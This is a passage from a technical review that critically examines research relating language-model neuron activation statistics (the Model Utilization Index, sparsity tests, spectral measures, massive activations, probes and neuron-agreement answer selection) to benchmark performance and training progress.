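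The researcher should choose the tensor, layers, tokens, measure and benchmark before seeing any results. Four tensors, three ranges of depth, five measures and three benchmarks allow 180 correlations, and about nine would be significant even if activations had nothing to do with performance. For late feed-forward layers, a reasonable choice is the average token kurtosis of the gated hidden activation at relative depths above 0.75, excluding special tokens. Outlier concentration in the top 1 percent of neurons could serve as a second measure.

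Most of the necessary software already exists. Chen and colleagues' code runs a fixed set of texts through each model and collects statistics. It would need another hook at the input to W_down to sum the fourth powers of the activations. The comparison would also need benchmark scores for exactly the same checkpoints.

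## Comparing models by the share of neurons they use

In *Model Utility Law*, Cao, Ying and colleagues (2025) proposed the Model Utilization Index (MUI), which measures how many neurons a model uses rather than how extreme their activations are. It is the share of the model's feed-forward neurons that count as active at least once while it answers a test set. They argue that if two models are equally accurate, the one with the lower MUI is more capable, much as a student who gets the same grade with less effort probably has more ability.

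### How the index works

The calculation has four steps.

1. The model answers a question, and every neuron gets a score for each token y of the answer:

   scoreᵢ(y) = aᵢ (vᵢ · w_y)

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation just before the model produces y, vᵢ is its output vector, and w_y is the token's vector in the vocabulary matrix. The score estimates how much the neuron directly raises the logit of y.

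2. In each layer, the highest-scoring neurons count as active for that answer. The cutoff is one neuron in a thousand, so a layer of 14,336 neurons has about 14 places.

3. The active neurons from all the answers go into one set, in which each neuron appears only once however often it was active.

4. The size of that set, divided by the number of feed-forward neurons in the model, is the MUI.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and a layer has 10,000 neurons, so that the ten strongest contributors are selected for each answer. The layer's MUI is 0.1 percent if the same ten are selected every time, and 10 percent if no two answers share a neuron. Ten neurons are selected per answer in both cases, so the MUI measures how much the strongest contributors change from one question to the next, not how many neurons a model needs for an answer. This makes the comparison with effort less convincing.

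This also complicates the link to heavy tails. A few neurons with large activations on nearly every token could keep the MUI low by repeatedly taking places in the count that would otherwise go to other neurons. Selective neurons, which respond to different content, would raise the MUI on a varied test. If better training makes neurons more selective, better models could have a higher MUI.

The score is approximate because it omits normalization and any effect that reaches the model's output through later layers. It is probably less reliable for early layers, because many later layers transform their output.

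### The fitted law

Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to general-purpose models, mostly with around 7 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They pooled the questions from six benchmarks:

MUI = −3.534 ln(P) + 26.049

P is accuracy, and both P and MUI are percentages. At 100% accuracy, the formula gives an MUI of 9.77%, which Cao and colleagues suggest may be a lower limit on utilization. They add that the datasets and interpretability methods may make this value imprecise.

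Predicting accuracy from MUI requires the inverse:

P = exp( (26.049 − MUI) / 3.534 )

An MUI of 12 predicts an accuracy of about 53 percent, and an MUI of 11 predicts about 71 percent. Each one-point fall in MUI multiplies the predicted accuracy by 1.33. An error of half a point in the MUI would change a predicted accuracy of 60 percent to 52 or 69 percent.

Changes of that size have already occurred between versions of the paper. Cao and colleagues posted the first version, *Revisiting LLM Evaluation through Mechanism Interpretability* (Cao, Ying and colleagues, 2025), in April 2025 and revised it in May. The first version has the same accuracies for these models but different MUI values, and its fitted curve is −4.632 ln(P) + 28.305. That curve gives a lower limit of 6.97 percent, compared with 9.77 in the revision, and at an MUI of 11 it predicts an accuracy of 42 percent, compared with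 71.

The limit also can't be a general property of language models, because MUI depends on the test set. Adding a question can add neurons to those counted as used but never remove any. The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen2.5. All values are percentages except the number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | 7B accuracy | 7B MUI | 14B accuracy | 14B MUI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 71.3 | 0.9 | 68.3 | 1.9 |
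| MBPP (programming) | 500 | 62.1 | 1.6 | 63.3 | 3.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1,172 | 86.8 | 5.4 | 91.5 | 10.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 84.5 | 2.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5,000 | 61.9 | 3.5 | 60.9 | 7.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 6,511 | 66.0 | 6.6 | 64.0 | 13.2 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 14,042 | 71.3 | 17.7 | 77.2 | 31.1 |

MUI mostly rises with the number of questions, but it also depends on their variety. Cao and colleagues found that about 600 questions spread over mathematics, programming and general knowledge gave Llama-3.1-8B roughly the same MUI as 1,200 questions of one kind. They propose using MUI to measure the diversity of a dataset, which seems a more natural use for it than ranking models. Models can be compared by MUI only if they are given exactly the same questions.

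The effect of answer length on MUI is harder to judge. The formula pools the scores from a whole answer before applying the cutoff, so a long answer should have no more places above the cutoff than a short one. MUI values of about 1 percent on HumanEval are consistent with this, because separate cutoffs for every token would probably select many more neurons. But one neuron can take several places by scoring highly on several tokens, so a very long answer might select fewer different neurons. Cao and colleagues found no significant difference between the longer and shorter halves of their samples, but they compared texts within a model, not answers from models with different length limits. The limit was 1,024 tokens for most models and 8,192 for two models trained to reason at length.

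### How well the law holds

The relation is looser within single benchmarks than one would expect of a law. The published figures cover eight general-purpose models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the six pooled benchmarks. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and MUI is −0.81 on GSM8K, between −0.51 and −0.66 on four others, and −0.43 on BIG-Bench Hard. All six correlations are negative, as predicted, but with eight models only the GSM8K result is statistically significant.

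Adding the four general-purpose models with 13 or 14 billion parameters weakens the relation further, changing the correlation on ARC-Challenge from −0.66 to −0.15. Cao and colleagues describe their results for larger models as basically consistent with their claims, but Qwen2.5-14B has about twice the MUI of the 7B model on every benchmark, with similar or better accuracy on most of them. MUI doesn't change steadily with size even within the Qwen2.5 family. The April version also included Qwen2.5-32B, which had a lower MUI than the 14B model on all seven benchmarks but a higher MUI than the 7B model on five.

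Cao and colleagues also tested whether MUI improves the ranking of models. They combined it with accuracy in a single score:

PUR = P / √MUI

Cao and colleagues ranked nine models by accuracy and by PUR, and compared both rankings with a reference ranking. The PUR ranking agreed with the reference slightly better, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.894, against 0.864 for accuracy. But they set the reference ranking by hand, guided by the plot of MUI against accuracy, so it naturally favors PUR, which includes MUI. They did this because they found no accepted ranking and considered the popular Arena scores, which come from people's votes between answers, too sensitive to style.

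Even with this advantage, PUR did better than accuracy on only three of the six benchmarks and worse on two. Most of the gain comes from ARC-Challenge, where the correlation rose from 0.667 to 0.883. Without that benchmark, accuracy alone has the higher average, 0.903 against 0.896.

The results also depend on how neurons are scored. In one check, Cao and colleagues ranked neurons by their activations rather than their contributions to the answer, and took the top ten in each layer. On MMLU, this moved Qwen2.5-7B from the second-lowest MUI of five models to the highest, although it was the most accurate of the five. The two methods' rankings of the models on MMLU have a Spearman correlation of only 0.20. Cao and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.921 between their main method and the alternatives. If that figure mixes benchmarks, much of the agreement could come from MMLU having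 a far higher MUI than HumanEval under any method. They acknowledge that other scoring methods produce more outliers and call for further work.

There is better evidence that the selected neurons matter to the answers. When Cao and colleagues switched off the top-scoring neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell much faster than when they switched off the same number at random. Switching off neurons selected on GSM8K hurt performance on GSM8K far more than on ARC-Challenge. This supports the way they select neurons, but it doesn't show that models with fewer selected neurons are better. They also found that MUI didn't differ significantly between questions a model answered correctly and questions it got wrong. They take this as a sign that the index is reliable, but it also means they found no link between MUI and success within a single model.

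### Specialized models, training and leaked questions

Cao and colleagues use changes in MUI and accuracy to diagnose what has happened to a model. They distinguish four directions.

| Direction | Accuracy | MUI | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving | Rises | Falls | Real improvement |
| Accumulating | Rises | Rises | One ability emphasized, perhaps at others' expense |
| Coarsening | Falls | Rises | Weaker at this task |
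| Collapsing | Falls | Falls | General breakdown |

Specialized models should accumulate on their own subject and coarsen on others. CodeLlama, a programming version of Llama 2, fits this pattern. On HumanEval, its accuracy is 34.1 percent versus 16.4 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and its MUI is 2.0 versus 1.0. On GSM8K, its accuracy is lower and its MUI is higher. Qwen2.5-Coder also fits, but Qwen2.5-Math doesn't. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math is more accurate than the general model, but both have an MUI of 2.3. On BIG-Bench Hard, its accuracy is 29.1 percent versus 66.0 for the general model, and its MUI is 3.7 versus 6.6. Both are lower, which counts as collapsing. Cao and colleagues say they saw collapsing only in models trained on test questions.

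MUI was measured at eight checkpoints during the training of OLMo-2-7B. On MMLU, accuracy rose from 42.5 percent after 0.5 trillion tokens to 53.2 percent after 3 trillion, while MUI rose from 16.7 to 25.6. By the final checkpoint, at about 3.9 trillion tokens, accuracy had reached 59.2 percent and MUI had fallen to 24.0. Over the eight checkpoints, the Spearman correlation between MUI and accuracy is 0.50 on MMLU and 0.38 on BIG-Bench Hard, whereas the correlation across models is negative. The least accurate checkpoint had the lowest MUI on both benchmarks, so a model that has learned little can also have a low MUI.

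Cao and colleagues describe this as accumulation followed by evolution near the end. The last step is unusual, though, because accuracy on GSM8K jumped from 16.8 to 68.2 percent in the final tenth of training, while MUI fell only from 5.4 to 5.1. An accuracy jump that large suggests a change in the training data.

To test the effect of contamination, Cao and colleagues trained copies of three models on test questions and their answers. They trained one copy of each model on the mathematics questions from GSM8K and MATH, and another on the programming questions from HumanEval and MBPP. They conclude that contamination raises accuracy without lowering MUI. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, for example, rose from 84.5 to 98.1 percent, and its MUI rose from 2.4 to 2.8.

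MUI rose in ten of the twelve combinations of model and leaked benchmark. It fell in the other two, both on MBPP. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 24.8 to 49.7 percent while its MUI fell from 1.7 to 1.5, and Llama 3.1's accuracy rose by 11 points while its MUI fell from 2.7 to 2.4. By the definitions above, both contaminated models were evolving, which is supposed to indicate real improvement.

Even where MUI rises as predicted, it can't distinguish training on leaked questions from legitimate specialization, which also leads to accumulation. To tell them apart, Cao and colleagues look for collapse on unrelated benchmarks, but that collapse is already visible in the accuracy scores. After training on the leaked mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 86.8 to 57.4 percent on ARC-Challenge and from 71.3 to 2.2 percent on HumanEval. The method also requires a clean copy of the same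 model for comparison, which an outside evaluator usually won't have.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended the MUI to mixture-of-experts models in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They multiply each neuron's score by the router's weight for its expert, then divide the number of neurons used by the total number in all experts, including unused ones. A model can therefore have a low MUI because its router sends few tokens to many of its experts.

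They tested 13 models on mostly the same benchmarks but used fewer questions from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, so the values aren't comparable with those for dense models. They report that newer models in a family have better scores and lower MUI. Qwen3-Next, for example, has a lower MUI than Qwen3-30B-A3B on all seven benchmarks and higher accuracy on six. But Qwen3-Next also has 513 experts per layer, compared with 128 in the older model, so the two differ in design as well as quality.

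Across all 13 models, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and MUI is positive on all seven benchmarks, from 0.16 on MMLU to 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard, whereas the law predicts a negative relation. On GSM8K, for example, DeepSeek-MoE and GPT-OSS-20B both have an MUI of 1.6, although their accuracies are 59.6 and 87.9 percent. Qwen3-30B-A3B is more accurate than either, at 90.0 percent, with an MUI of 7.2. With 13 models, correlations below about 0.55 could be due to chance, and the models vary greatly in size and design.

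Ying and colleagues emphasize the very low MUI of the GPT-OSS models, which they take as a sign of strong generalization. This finding depends on how they score neurons. Their main formula uses the gate's output but leaves out the other factor in a gated neuron's activation. Including both factors gave similar results, with GPT-OSS-20B still lowest, but ranking neurons by activation alone roughly tripled that model's MUI.

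| Model | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MBPP | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, main method | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, activation alone | 4.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, activation alone | 3.4 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, activation alone | 2.9 | 7.8 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

Ying and colleagues write that GPT-OSS consistently has the lowest MUI among models of its scale, but when MUI is computed from activation alone, both small DeepSeek models have lower values on all four benchmarks. The results may differ because neurons in GPT-OSS-20B vary more in their effect on the vocabulary scores, so the same few repeatedly rank highest when the method accounts for that effect.

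Ying and colleagues also followed ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, and describe the same two phases as in OLMo-2. On MBPP, however, MUI rose from 2.4 to 3.2 while accuracy rose from 10.4 to 23.8 percent, and MUI did not later fall. They suggest that the model needed more programming data. Their evidence for the second phase includes GSM8K, but accuracy there never exceeded 6.4 percent, so a change in MUI could reflect little improvement. They acknowledge that a direct quantitative link between MUI, performance and generalization is still difficult to establish.

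### Neurons needed for each token

Switching off a model's weakest neurons, as in Goodfire's sparsity test, is a more direct way to measure how many it uses. inneratom-ai applied that test to 23 open models (17 dense and six mixture-of-experts) with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and looked for the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss within Goodfire's 2.9 percent.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

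| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share and the number move in opposite directions because the total grows faster than the number needed:

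number needed = share × total neurons

From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, while the share needed falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. The number needed therefore grows about 20-fold between these two models, or approximately as the total raised to the power 0.84. Any power between 0 and 1 makes the number needed rise and the share fall as the total grows, so both trends can follow from one smooth relation with size.

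Depth accounts for part of the increase. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers of 2,048 neurons, and the largest has 62 layers of 21,504. The number of neurons needed per layer rises from about 780 to 4,600, or sixfold, while the number of layers rises 3.4-fold. inneratom-ai attributes most of the increase in the mixture-of-experts versions of Granite to the extra layers.

The share of neurons a model uses describes how concentrated its computation is relative to its capacity. This share falls as models get larger, which is consistent with heavier tails in larger models. The number of neurons used is how many a researcher would have to examine to explain a prediction, and by that standard larger models are harder to understand. Neither figure shows whether one model outperforms another of the same size, because inneratom-ai compared models by size and not by benchmark accuracy.

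Setting the allowed rise in loss as a percentage also affects the comparison. A 2.9 percent rise is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 for a better model with a loss of 2.0. Better models therefore face a stricter absolute limit, which may increase the number of neurons they appear to need. Repeating the test with the same absolute limit for every model would show how much of the increase depends on this choice.

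The share needed per token can also be high when MUI is low, or the reverse. A model that uses the same half of its neurons on every token would need a large share per token, but its MUI could be low if the strongest contributors never change. A model that uses a different 1 percent of its neurons for each subject would need a tiny share per token but could have a high MUI on a varied test. So inneratom-ai's result that larger models need a smaller share is not evidence for the law that Cao and colleagues proposed.

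## Following one model through training and across prompts

Researchers can compare a model with itself, using either checkpoints from one training run or different prompts given to the finished model. The size, design and tokenizer then stay the same, which removes most of the differences that complicate comparisons between models. The highest published correlations between feed-forward activations and performance come from training runs, but they are hard to interpret.

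### Spectral measures and loss during training

Jha and Reagen trained small models from scratch and tracked how the variance of the neurons' activations was spread over directions. Their main model is a version of GPT-2 with 125 million parameters and 12 layers, trained for 41,000 steps on 2.1 billion tokens of Python code. At many points in training, they calculated their spectral measures before and after the nonlinearity, and they correlated each measure with the evaluation loss, the logarithm of perplexity on held-out text. The results for the ReLU version were as follows.

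| Measure | Correlation with loss, before the nonlinearity | After the nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral entropy | −0.992 | −0.924 |
| Participation ratio | −0.957 | −0.945 |
| Early eigenvalue enrichment | 0.936 | 0.980 |

Loss consistently fell as the variance of the model's activations spread over more directions.

RMS kurtosis can't exceed the number of neurons divided by the participation ratio, if both are calculated after subtracting each neuron's mean. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the typical layer of 3,072 neurons ended training with a participation ratio of about 1,000, so its RMS kurtosis was at most about 3 and no small group of neurons dominated its variance. Neuron kurtosis could still have been high, because a neuron can respond very selectively without having more variance than the other neurons.

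The Jha and Reagen project page reports correlations with loss above 0.92 in magnitude for all their measures. That fits the ReLU model but not the GELU model, where spectral entropy after the nonlinearity had a correlation of −0.87 with loss. In GELU models of eight widths, this correlation ranged from −0.84 to −0.87.

The correlations after the nonlinearity also depend on using every token in the batch. When Jha and Reagen recalculated the measures from half of the tokens, the correlation for the participation ratio shrank from about −0.94 to −0.24, and with a quarter of the tokens it was 0.05. The correlations before the nonlinearity hardly changed. Jha and Reagen attribute the drop to noise in the middle and smaller eigenvalues, but the participation ratio gives those little weight. Sampling noise should also shrink as tokens are added, yet the correlation with half of the tokens was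 little better than with 5 percent. The cause remains unclear, and it matters because the activations after the nonlinearity multiply the neurons' output vectors.

### Why any two trends correlate

Two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. Suppose a researcher records two measures at six checkpoints:

first measure: 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8

second measure: 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9

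Pearson's r is 0.98. The changes from one checkpoint to the next look quite different:

first measure: 1, 2, 1, 2, 1

second measure: 2, 1, 2, 1, 2

Here r is −1, so the second measure rises slowly whenever the first rises quickly. Correlating the two series after subtracting a straight-line trend from each also gives −1. The 0.98 reflects only that both series rise.

A simple model shows how little it takes to get a high correlation. Let both measures follow the same trend, and give each its own independent fluctuations with a standard deviation q times that of the trend. Then, with enough checkpoints,

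r ≈ 1 / (1 + q²)

Fluctuations a tenth as large as the trend give a correlation of 0.99, and fluctuations half as large still give 0.80. We would therefore expect a correlation like the −0.992 between spectral entropy and loss from any two smooth curves that move in opposite directions. Saving more checkpoints doesn't help because it only samples the same two curves more finely, so a p-value that treats checkpoints as independent observations is far too small.

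Correlating the changes between checkpoints removes the shared trend. But if the checkpoints are close together, the changes are mostly noise, which can hide a real relation. And if the researcher calculates both measures on the same batch of text, an unusual batch can shift both and make them look related when they aren't.

Comparing several runs at the same training step is more informative than following a single run. If runs with a higher participation ratio at step 10,000 also tend to have lower loss at that step, the amount of training can't explain the correlation. Within a single run, the logarithm of the step number is a good baseline because it usually correlates strongly with loss too. A statistic adds information only if it predicts loss better than this baseline.

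Some activation measures both rise and fall during training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that the effective rank of hidden states in OLMo and Pythia models collapsed early in training, then grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again. The MUI of OLMo-2-7B rose for most of training before falling slightly. Since loss normally keeps falling throughout, its correlation with such a measure can be positive or negative depending on which part of the run the checkpoints cover.

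### Comparing architectures and optimizers

Jha and Reagen also compared separate runs at the end of training, which avoids the shared trend, but separate runs can differ in other ways. In one comparison, they varied the number of neurons per layer from 768 to 6,144 and correlated the final participation ratio with perplexity across the eight widths. With the ratio measured after the nonlinearity, the correlation was −1.00 for GELU, −0.97 for ReLU and −0.89 for SwiGLU.

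Wider layers have more parameters, which should lower perplexity, and they also allow a higher participation ratio. In the GELU models, the median participation ratio rose from 292 at the smallest width to 1,822 at the largest, but divided by the width, it fell from 0.38 to 0.30. The wider models used a slightly smaller share of the available directions, so correlating perplexity with that share instead of the raw ratio would probably reverse the sign of the correlation.

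The correlation with perplexity depended heavily on the tensor and measure used. In ReLU models without normalization layers, the correlation between final spectral entropy and perplexity was 0.03 before the nonlinearity and −0.99 after it. In models with GeGLU, a gated design, the correlation after the nonlinearity was −0.57 for spectral entropy and −0.94 for the participation ratio.

Jha and Reagen conclude that researchers could rank designs using short preliminary runs instead of training each one fully. But these correlations relate measures taken at the end of training to final perplexity. For short runs to suffice, a measure taken partway through training would have to predict the designs' final order better than the loss at the same point does.

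A second comparison varied whether the normalization layers sit before each attention and feed-forward layer (PreLN), after it (PostLN), or in a mixture of both positions (MixLN). In GPT-2, the perplexities for PreLN, PostLN and MixLN were 2.71, 2.83 and 2.81, and the median participation ratios were 1,002, 240 and 274. The model with the lowest perplexity therefore had by far the highest ratio. The results for the LLaMA-style models are less clear. At 70 million parameters PostLN was best, and Jha and Reagen point to its higher spectral entropy in the deeper layers. At 130 million parameters PreLN was best, although PostLN had higher entropy in layers 6 to 9, and they point instead to the remaining layers. Among a dozen layers, one can usually find some where the entropy matches the performance ranking.

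The optimizers gave more consistent results. AdamW is standard, while Muon and Dion are newer and even out the size of each weight update across directions. The table shows the perplexity of GPT-2 models trained on web text.

| Optimizer | 350 million parameters, 512-token context | 160 million, 512 tokens | 160 million, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 33.2 | 39.3 | 34.3 |
| Dion | 27.7 | 33.6 | 29.3 |
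| Muon | 25.7 | 31.0 | 27.1 |

In all three settings, the spectrum after the nonlinearity was also flattest with Muon and most top-heavy with AdamW. Yet AdamW had the largest increase in participation ratio from before the nonlinearity to after it. Jha and Reagen explain that AdamW lets the variance collapse into a few directions before the nonlinearity, and the nonlinearity then restores only part of what was lost. A large increase can therefore be a sign of a problem earlier in the layer.

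Three optimizers is a small sample, and an optimizer can change both the spectrum and the perplexity without either affecting the other. The constrained models described earlier also include a clear exception, a model with a participation ratio above 600 that predicted text worse than the one with about 200. Jha and Reagen write that their measures don't directly predict how well a model does on downstream tasks.

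### Massive activations in Pythia

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tracked massive activations through the training of nine Pythia models, using at least 37 checkpoints from each. At every layer, they divided the largest value in the residual stream by the median. None of the models had massive activations at the start of training. By the end, the ratio was 83 in the model with 14 million parameters, 2,350 in the model with 1.4 billion and 3,200 in the model with 12 billion.

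The course of training differed by layer. In the middle layers, the ratio rose roughly with the logarithm of the training step and was still rising at the final step, 143,000. In the first few and last few layers, it rose quickly, peaked within about the first 60,000 steps and then declined. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted both patterns with one formula:

ratio = A e^(−λx) log(x) + K, where x = γt + t₀

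t is the training step, and the other five letters are constants fitted separately for each layer. If λ is zero, the curve is logarithmic, and a larger λ makes it peak and decline. Over 188 layers, the formula explained 98.4 percent of the variance on average. But many formulas with five constants would fit a smooth curve well, often with only a few dozen points to match, so the close fit is better evidence that the curves are smooth than that the formula is right.

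The ratio is hard to use for tracking performance because its trend differs between layers. As loss declines over the second half of training, the ratio rises in a middle layer and falls in a late one, so the same statistic would appear to show improvement in one layer and decline in the other. In the middle layers the ratio does not change direction, but it grows with the logarithm of the step number and so adds little information beyond the step number itself.

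Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also tried to predict the fitted constants from a model's design, such as its width, number of attention heads and layer position. The best method for each constant explained 85 percent of the variance in K, the level the ratio approaches in the long run, but only 5.6 percent in γ, which strongly affects when the peak occurs. The 188 layers come from only nine designs in one family, and the test apparently held out individual layers rather than whole models, so it may overstate how well the method would work on a new design.

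### Predicting scores with a fitted probe

Hidden states can contain information about performance that no single summary statistic captures. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to estimate from a model's hidden states the chance that a checkpoint would answer a given question correctly. They wanted to monitor a training run without having the model generate thousands of answers at every checkpoint.

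To create the training data, a checkpoint of OLMo3-7B answered each question eight times. The probe learned to predict the share of correct answers from the hidden states for the question alone. The best version tested is a small transformer. Each of its layers takes in a compressed copy of the hidden states from the corresponding layer of the large model, so the probe can track how the large model's processing changes from layer to layer.

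The predictions were scored with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows results at one checkpoint late in pretraining.

| Predictor | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit based on loss | 0.619 | 0.459 | 0.580 |
| Linear probe | 0.504 | 0.602 | 0.581 |
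| Small transformer probe | 0.783 | 0.674 | 0.789 |

The linear probe predicts from a weighted sum of hidden-state values, and it did little better than guessing on most benchmarks. This shows how much the more flexible probe gained, but it doesn't rule out kurtosis, which isn't a weighted sum. The flexible probe learned from thousands of labeled questions on several benchmarks, while a single statistic needs no fitting or labels. Liu and colleagues report that a probe fitted on an early checkpoint still works on later ones and cuts evaluation time from about an hour to about three minutes. The first evaluation, which supplies the labels, still takes the full time.

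AUROC measures how well the probe separates easy questions from hard ones at a given checkpoint, so it can't show whether the probe tracks the model's progress. A probe that had learned only which questions tend to be hard could have a high AUROC at every checkpoint, even if its predictions didn't change as the model improved. Comparing the average prediction at each checkpoint with the model's actual accuracy there would reveal this problem.

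### Osman and colleagues' negative result

Comparing prompts in a finished model avoids training trends. Osman and colleagues did this for in-context learning, in which a prompt contains a worked example before the question. Some examples help the model more than others, and the researchers wanted to know whether they could use activations to identify the helpful ones.

The main experiments used two base models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, and three multiple-choice or true-or-false benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. They took about 1,000 candidate examples from each benchmark's training questions and paired every candidate with every test question. ARC-Challenge had 1,119 candidates and 1,172 test questions, which made about 1.3 million prompts per model. A smaller set of tests used GSM8K, which requires written-out solutions, with Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the chat version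 of Llama-3.1-8B.

For each prompt, they ran the model once and calculated six statistics on the output of each layer and of the embedding layer:

- the mean absolute value
- the variance
- the skewness
- the kurtosis
- the largest absolute value anywhere in the prompt
- the largest value for each token, averaged over tokens

They averaged each statistic over all layers, and then over all the prompts that contained the same candidate example:

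score(example) = average over test questions of [average over layers of the statistic]

Finally, they correlated the examples' scores with the model's accuracy when given those examples. They repeated the whole procedure with four attention masks, which determine the tokens each token can attend to.

The Spearman correlation never exceeded 0.33 in magnitude for any task, model or statistic, and most values were much smaller. On ARC-Challenge, Osman and colleagues also picked the examples with the lowest, middle and highest score on each statistic and tested Llama-3.2-3B with them. None of these picks was the best available example. The researchers conclude that these statistics should not be used to choose examples.

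Some of the correlations are weak rather than absent. A low p-value is evidence against a correlation of zero, but Osman and colleagues read the low p-values in several of their tests as strong evidence of no correlation. With 1,000 examples, any correlation stronger than about 0.06 is statistically significant. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11 percent of the variance in the ranks, which is too little to pick out good examples reliably. Noise in the accuracy scores probably doesn't explain the weak results, since each score is based on at least 500 test questions.

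The massive activation at the first token is a more likely reason. On GSM8K, with the standard mask, the largest activation in Llama-3.2-3B was exactly the same for every prompt, so its correlation with accuracy was undefined. With this mask, the first token's activations are the same whenever prompts begin with the same token, so the recordings included a constant extreme value. If T is the number of tokens, d the number of coordinates, A the extreme value and E the sum of all the other squares, then

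kurtosis ≈ T × d × A⁴ / (A² + E)²

Only T and E change here from prompt to prompt, and E grows with T. The kurtosis that Osman and colleagues measured may therefore depend more on the length of an example than on how the model processes it. They could have checked this simply by leaving out the first token.

Averaging over layers makes this worse. A layer with a massive activation can have a kurtosis hundreds of times that of a layer without one, so the average mostly reflects the layers with extreme values. A relation confined to the late layers would hardly affect it. Osman and colleagues repeated the analysis in an appendix for the embedding layer and each of the 28 layers separately, and again found no useful correlation. They tested only Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, so single layers may still show one in other models or tasks.

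Osman and colleagues suggest that superposition explains their result. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so each coordinate mixes several features and simple statistics on the coordinates blur them together. They did not test this explanation, and they propose sparse autoencoders as a next step. Superposition would apply most naturally to the hidden states they recorded. It is a weaker reason to expect the same failure from feed-forward neurons, which Shone and Dunlap found rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once.

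### Neuron agreement and correct answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, found that neuron activations can help pick out correct answers. They had three models answer each question 64 times: Qwen3-4B in its thinking and instruct versions, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They then used the activations to choose one of the 64 answers without an answer key.

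They score neurons much as Cao and colleagues do for the MUI, but count the 500 strongest contributors to each token, across the whole model, as active. They combine the active neurons from all the tokens into one set for each answer, then use these sets to choose an answer in two main ways. One rule picks the answer with the smallest set. The other compares the sets of two answers with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons they share divided by the number that appear in either, and picks the answer most similar to its nearest neighbors.

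Chen and colleagues first noticed the pattern in the thinking model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Correct answers activated fewer different neurons than incorrect ones, and the sets of neurons they activated were more alike. The table shows percentage accuracy on the 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and benchmark | Average answer | Majority vote | Most similar set | Smallest set | Smallest set, first 32 tokens |
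|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B thinking, AIME | 74.6 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-4B thinking, GPQA | 66.3 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.7 | 67.7 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, AIME | 70.6 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 58.1 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 61.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B instruct, AIME | 51.7 | 66.7 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B instruct, GPQA | 59.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 63.1 |

Choosing the answer with the smallest set beat the average answer in all six cases, by 0.4 to 10.4 points. A majority vote, which takes the most common final answer, did even better in all six. On AIME, the score from one random answer per problem would have a standard error of up to about 6 points, so the smaller gains there could be due to chance.

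The set can only grow as an answer gets longer, so the smallest set will often belong to a short answer. If wrong answers tend to be longer, length alone could explain the result. The last column of the table is for a test that compares the answers at equal length. Chen and colleagues stopped all 64 answers after 32 tokens, kept the one with the smallest set and let the model finish only that one. Accuracy was still above average in five of the six cases and equal to it in the sixth, while the number of generated tokens fell by about 98 percent.

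Some of the signal may reflect the model's confidence. In the thinking model, the number of active neurons rose with the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the model is unsure of the next token. Entropy can be computed from the output probabilities without recording any neurons. Chen and colleagues show that answers with similar sets of active neurons can have quite different entropy, so the sets contain information that entropy doesn't. But they compare their method only with the average answer and the majority vote, so their results don't show whether selecting answers by neuron sets works better than selecting them by entropy.

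The pattern weakens on programming tasks. Across three benchmarks and three models, the answer with the smallest set of activated neurons did worse than the average answer in seven of nine cases, and choosing the answer with the largest set was sometimes better. The answer with the most similar set beat the average in five of the nine. Chen and colleagues suggest that the number of neurons is less informative here because programs can be correct in many different ways and draw on broader knowledge.

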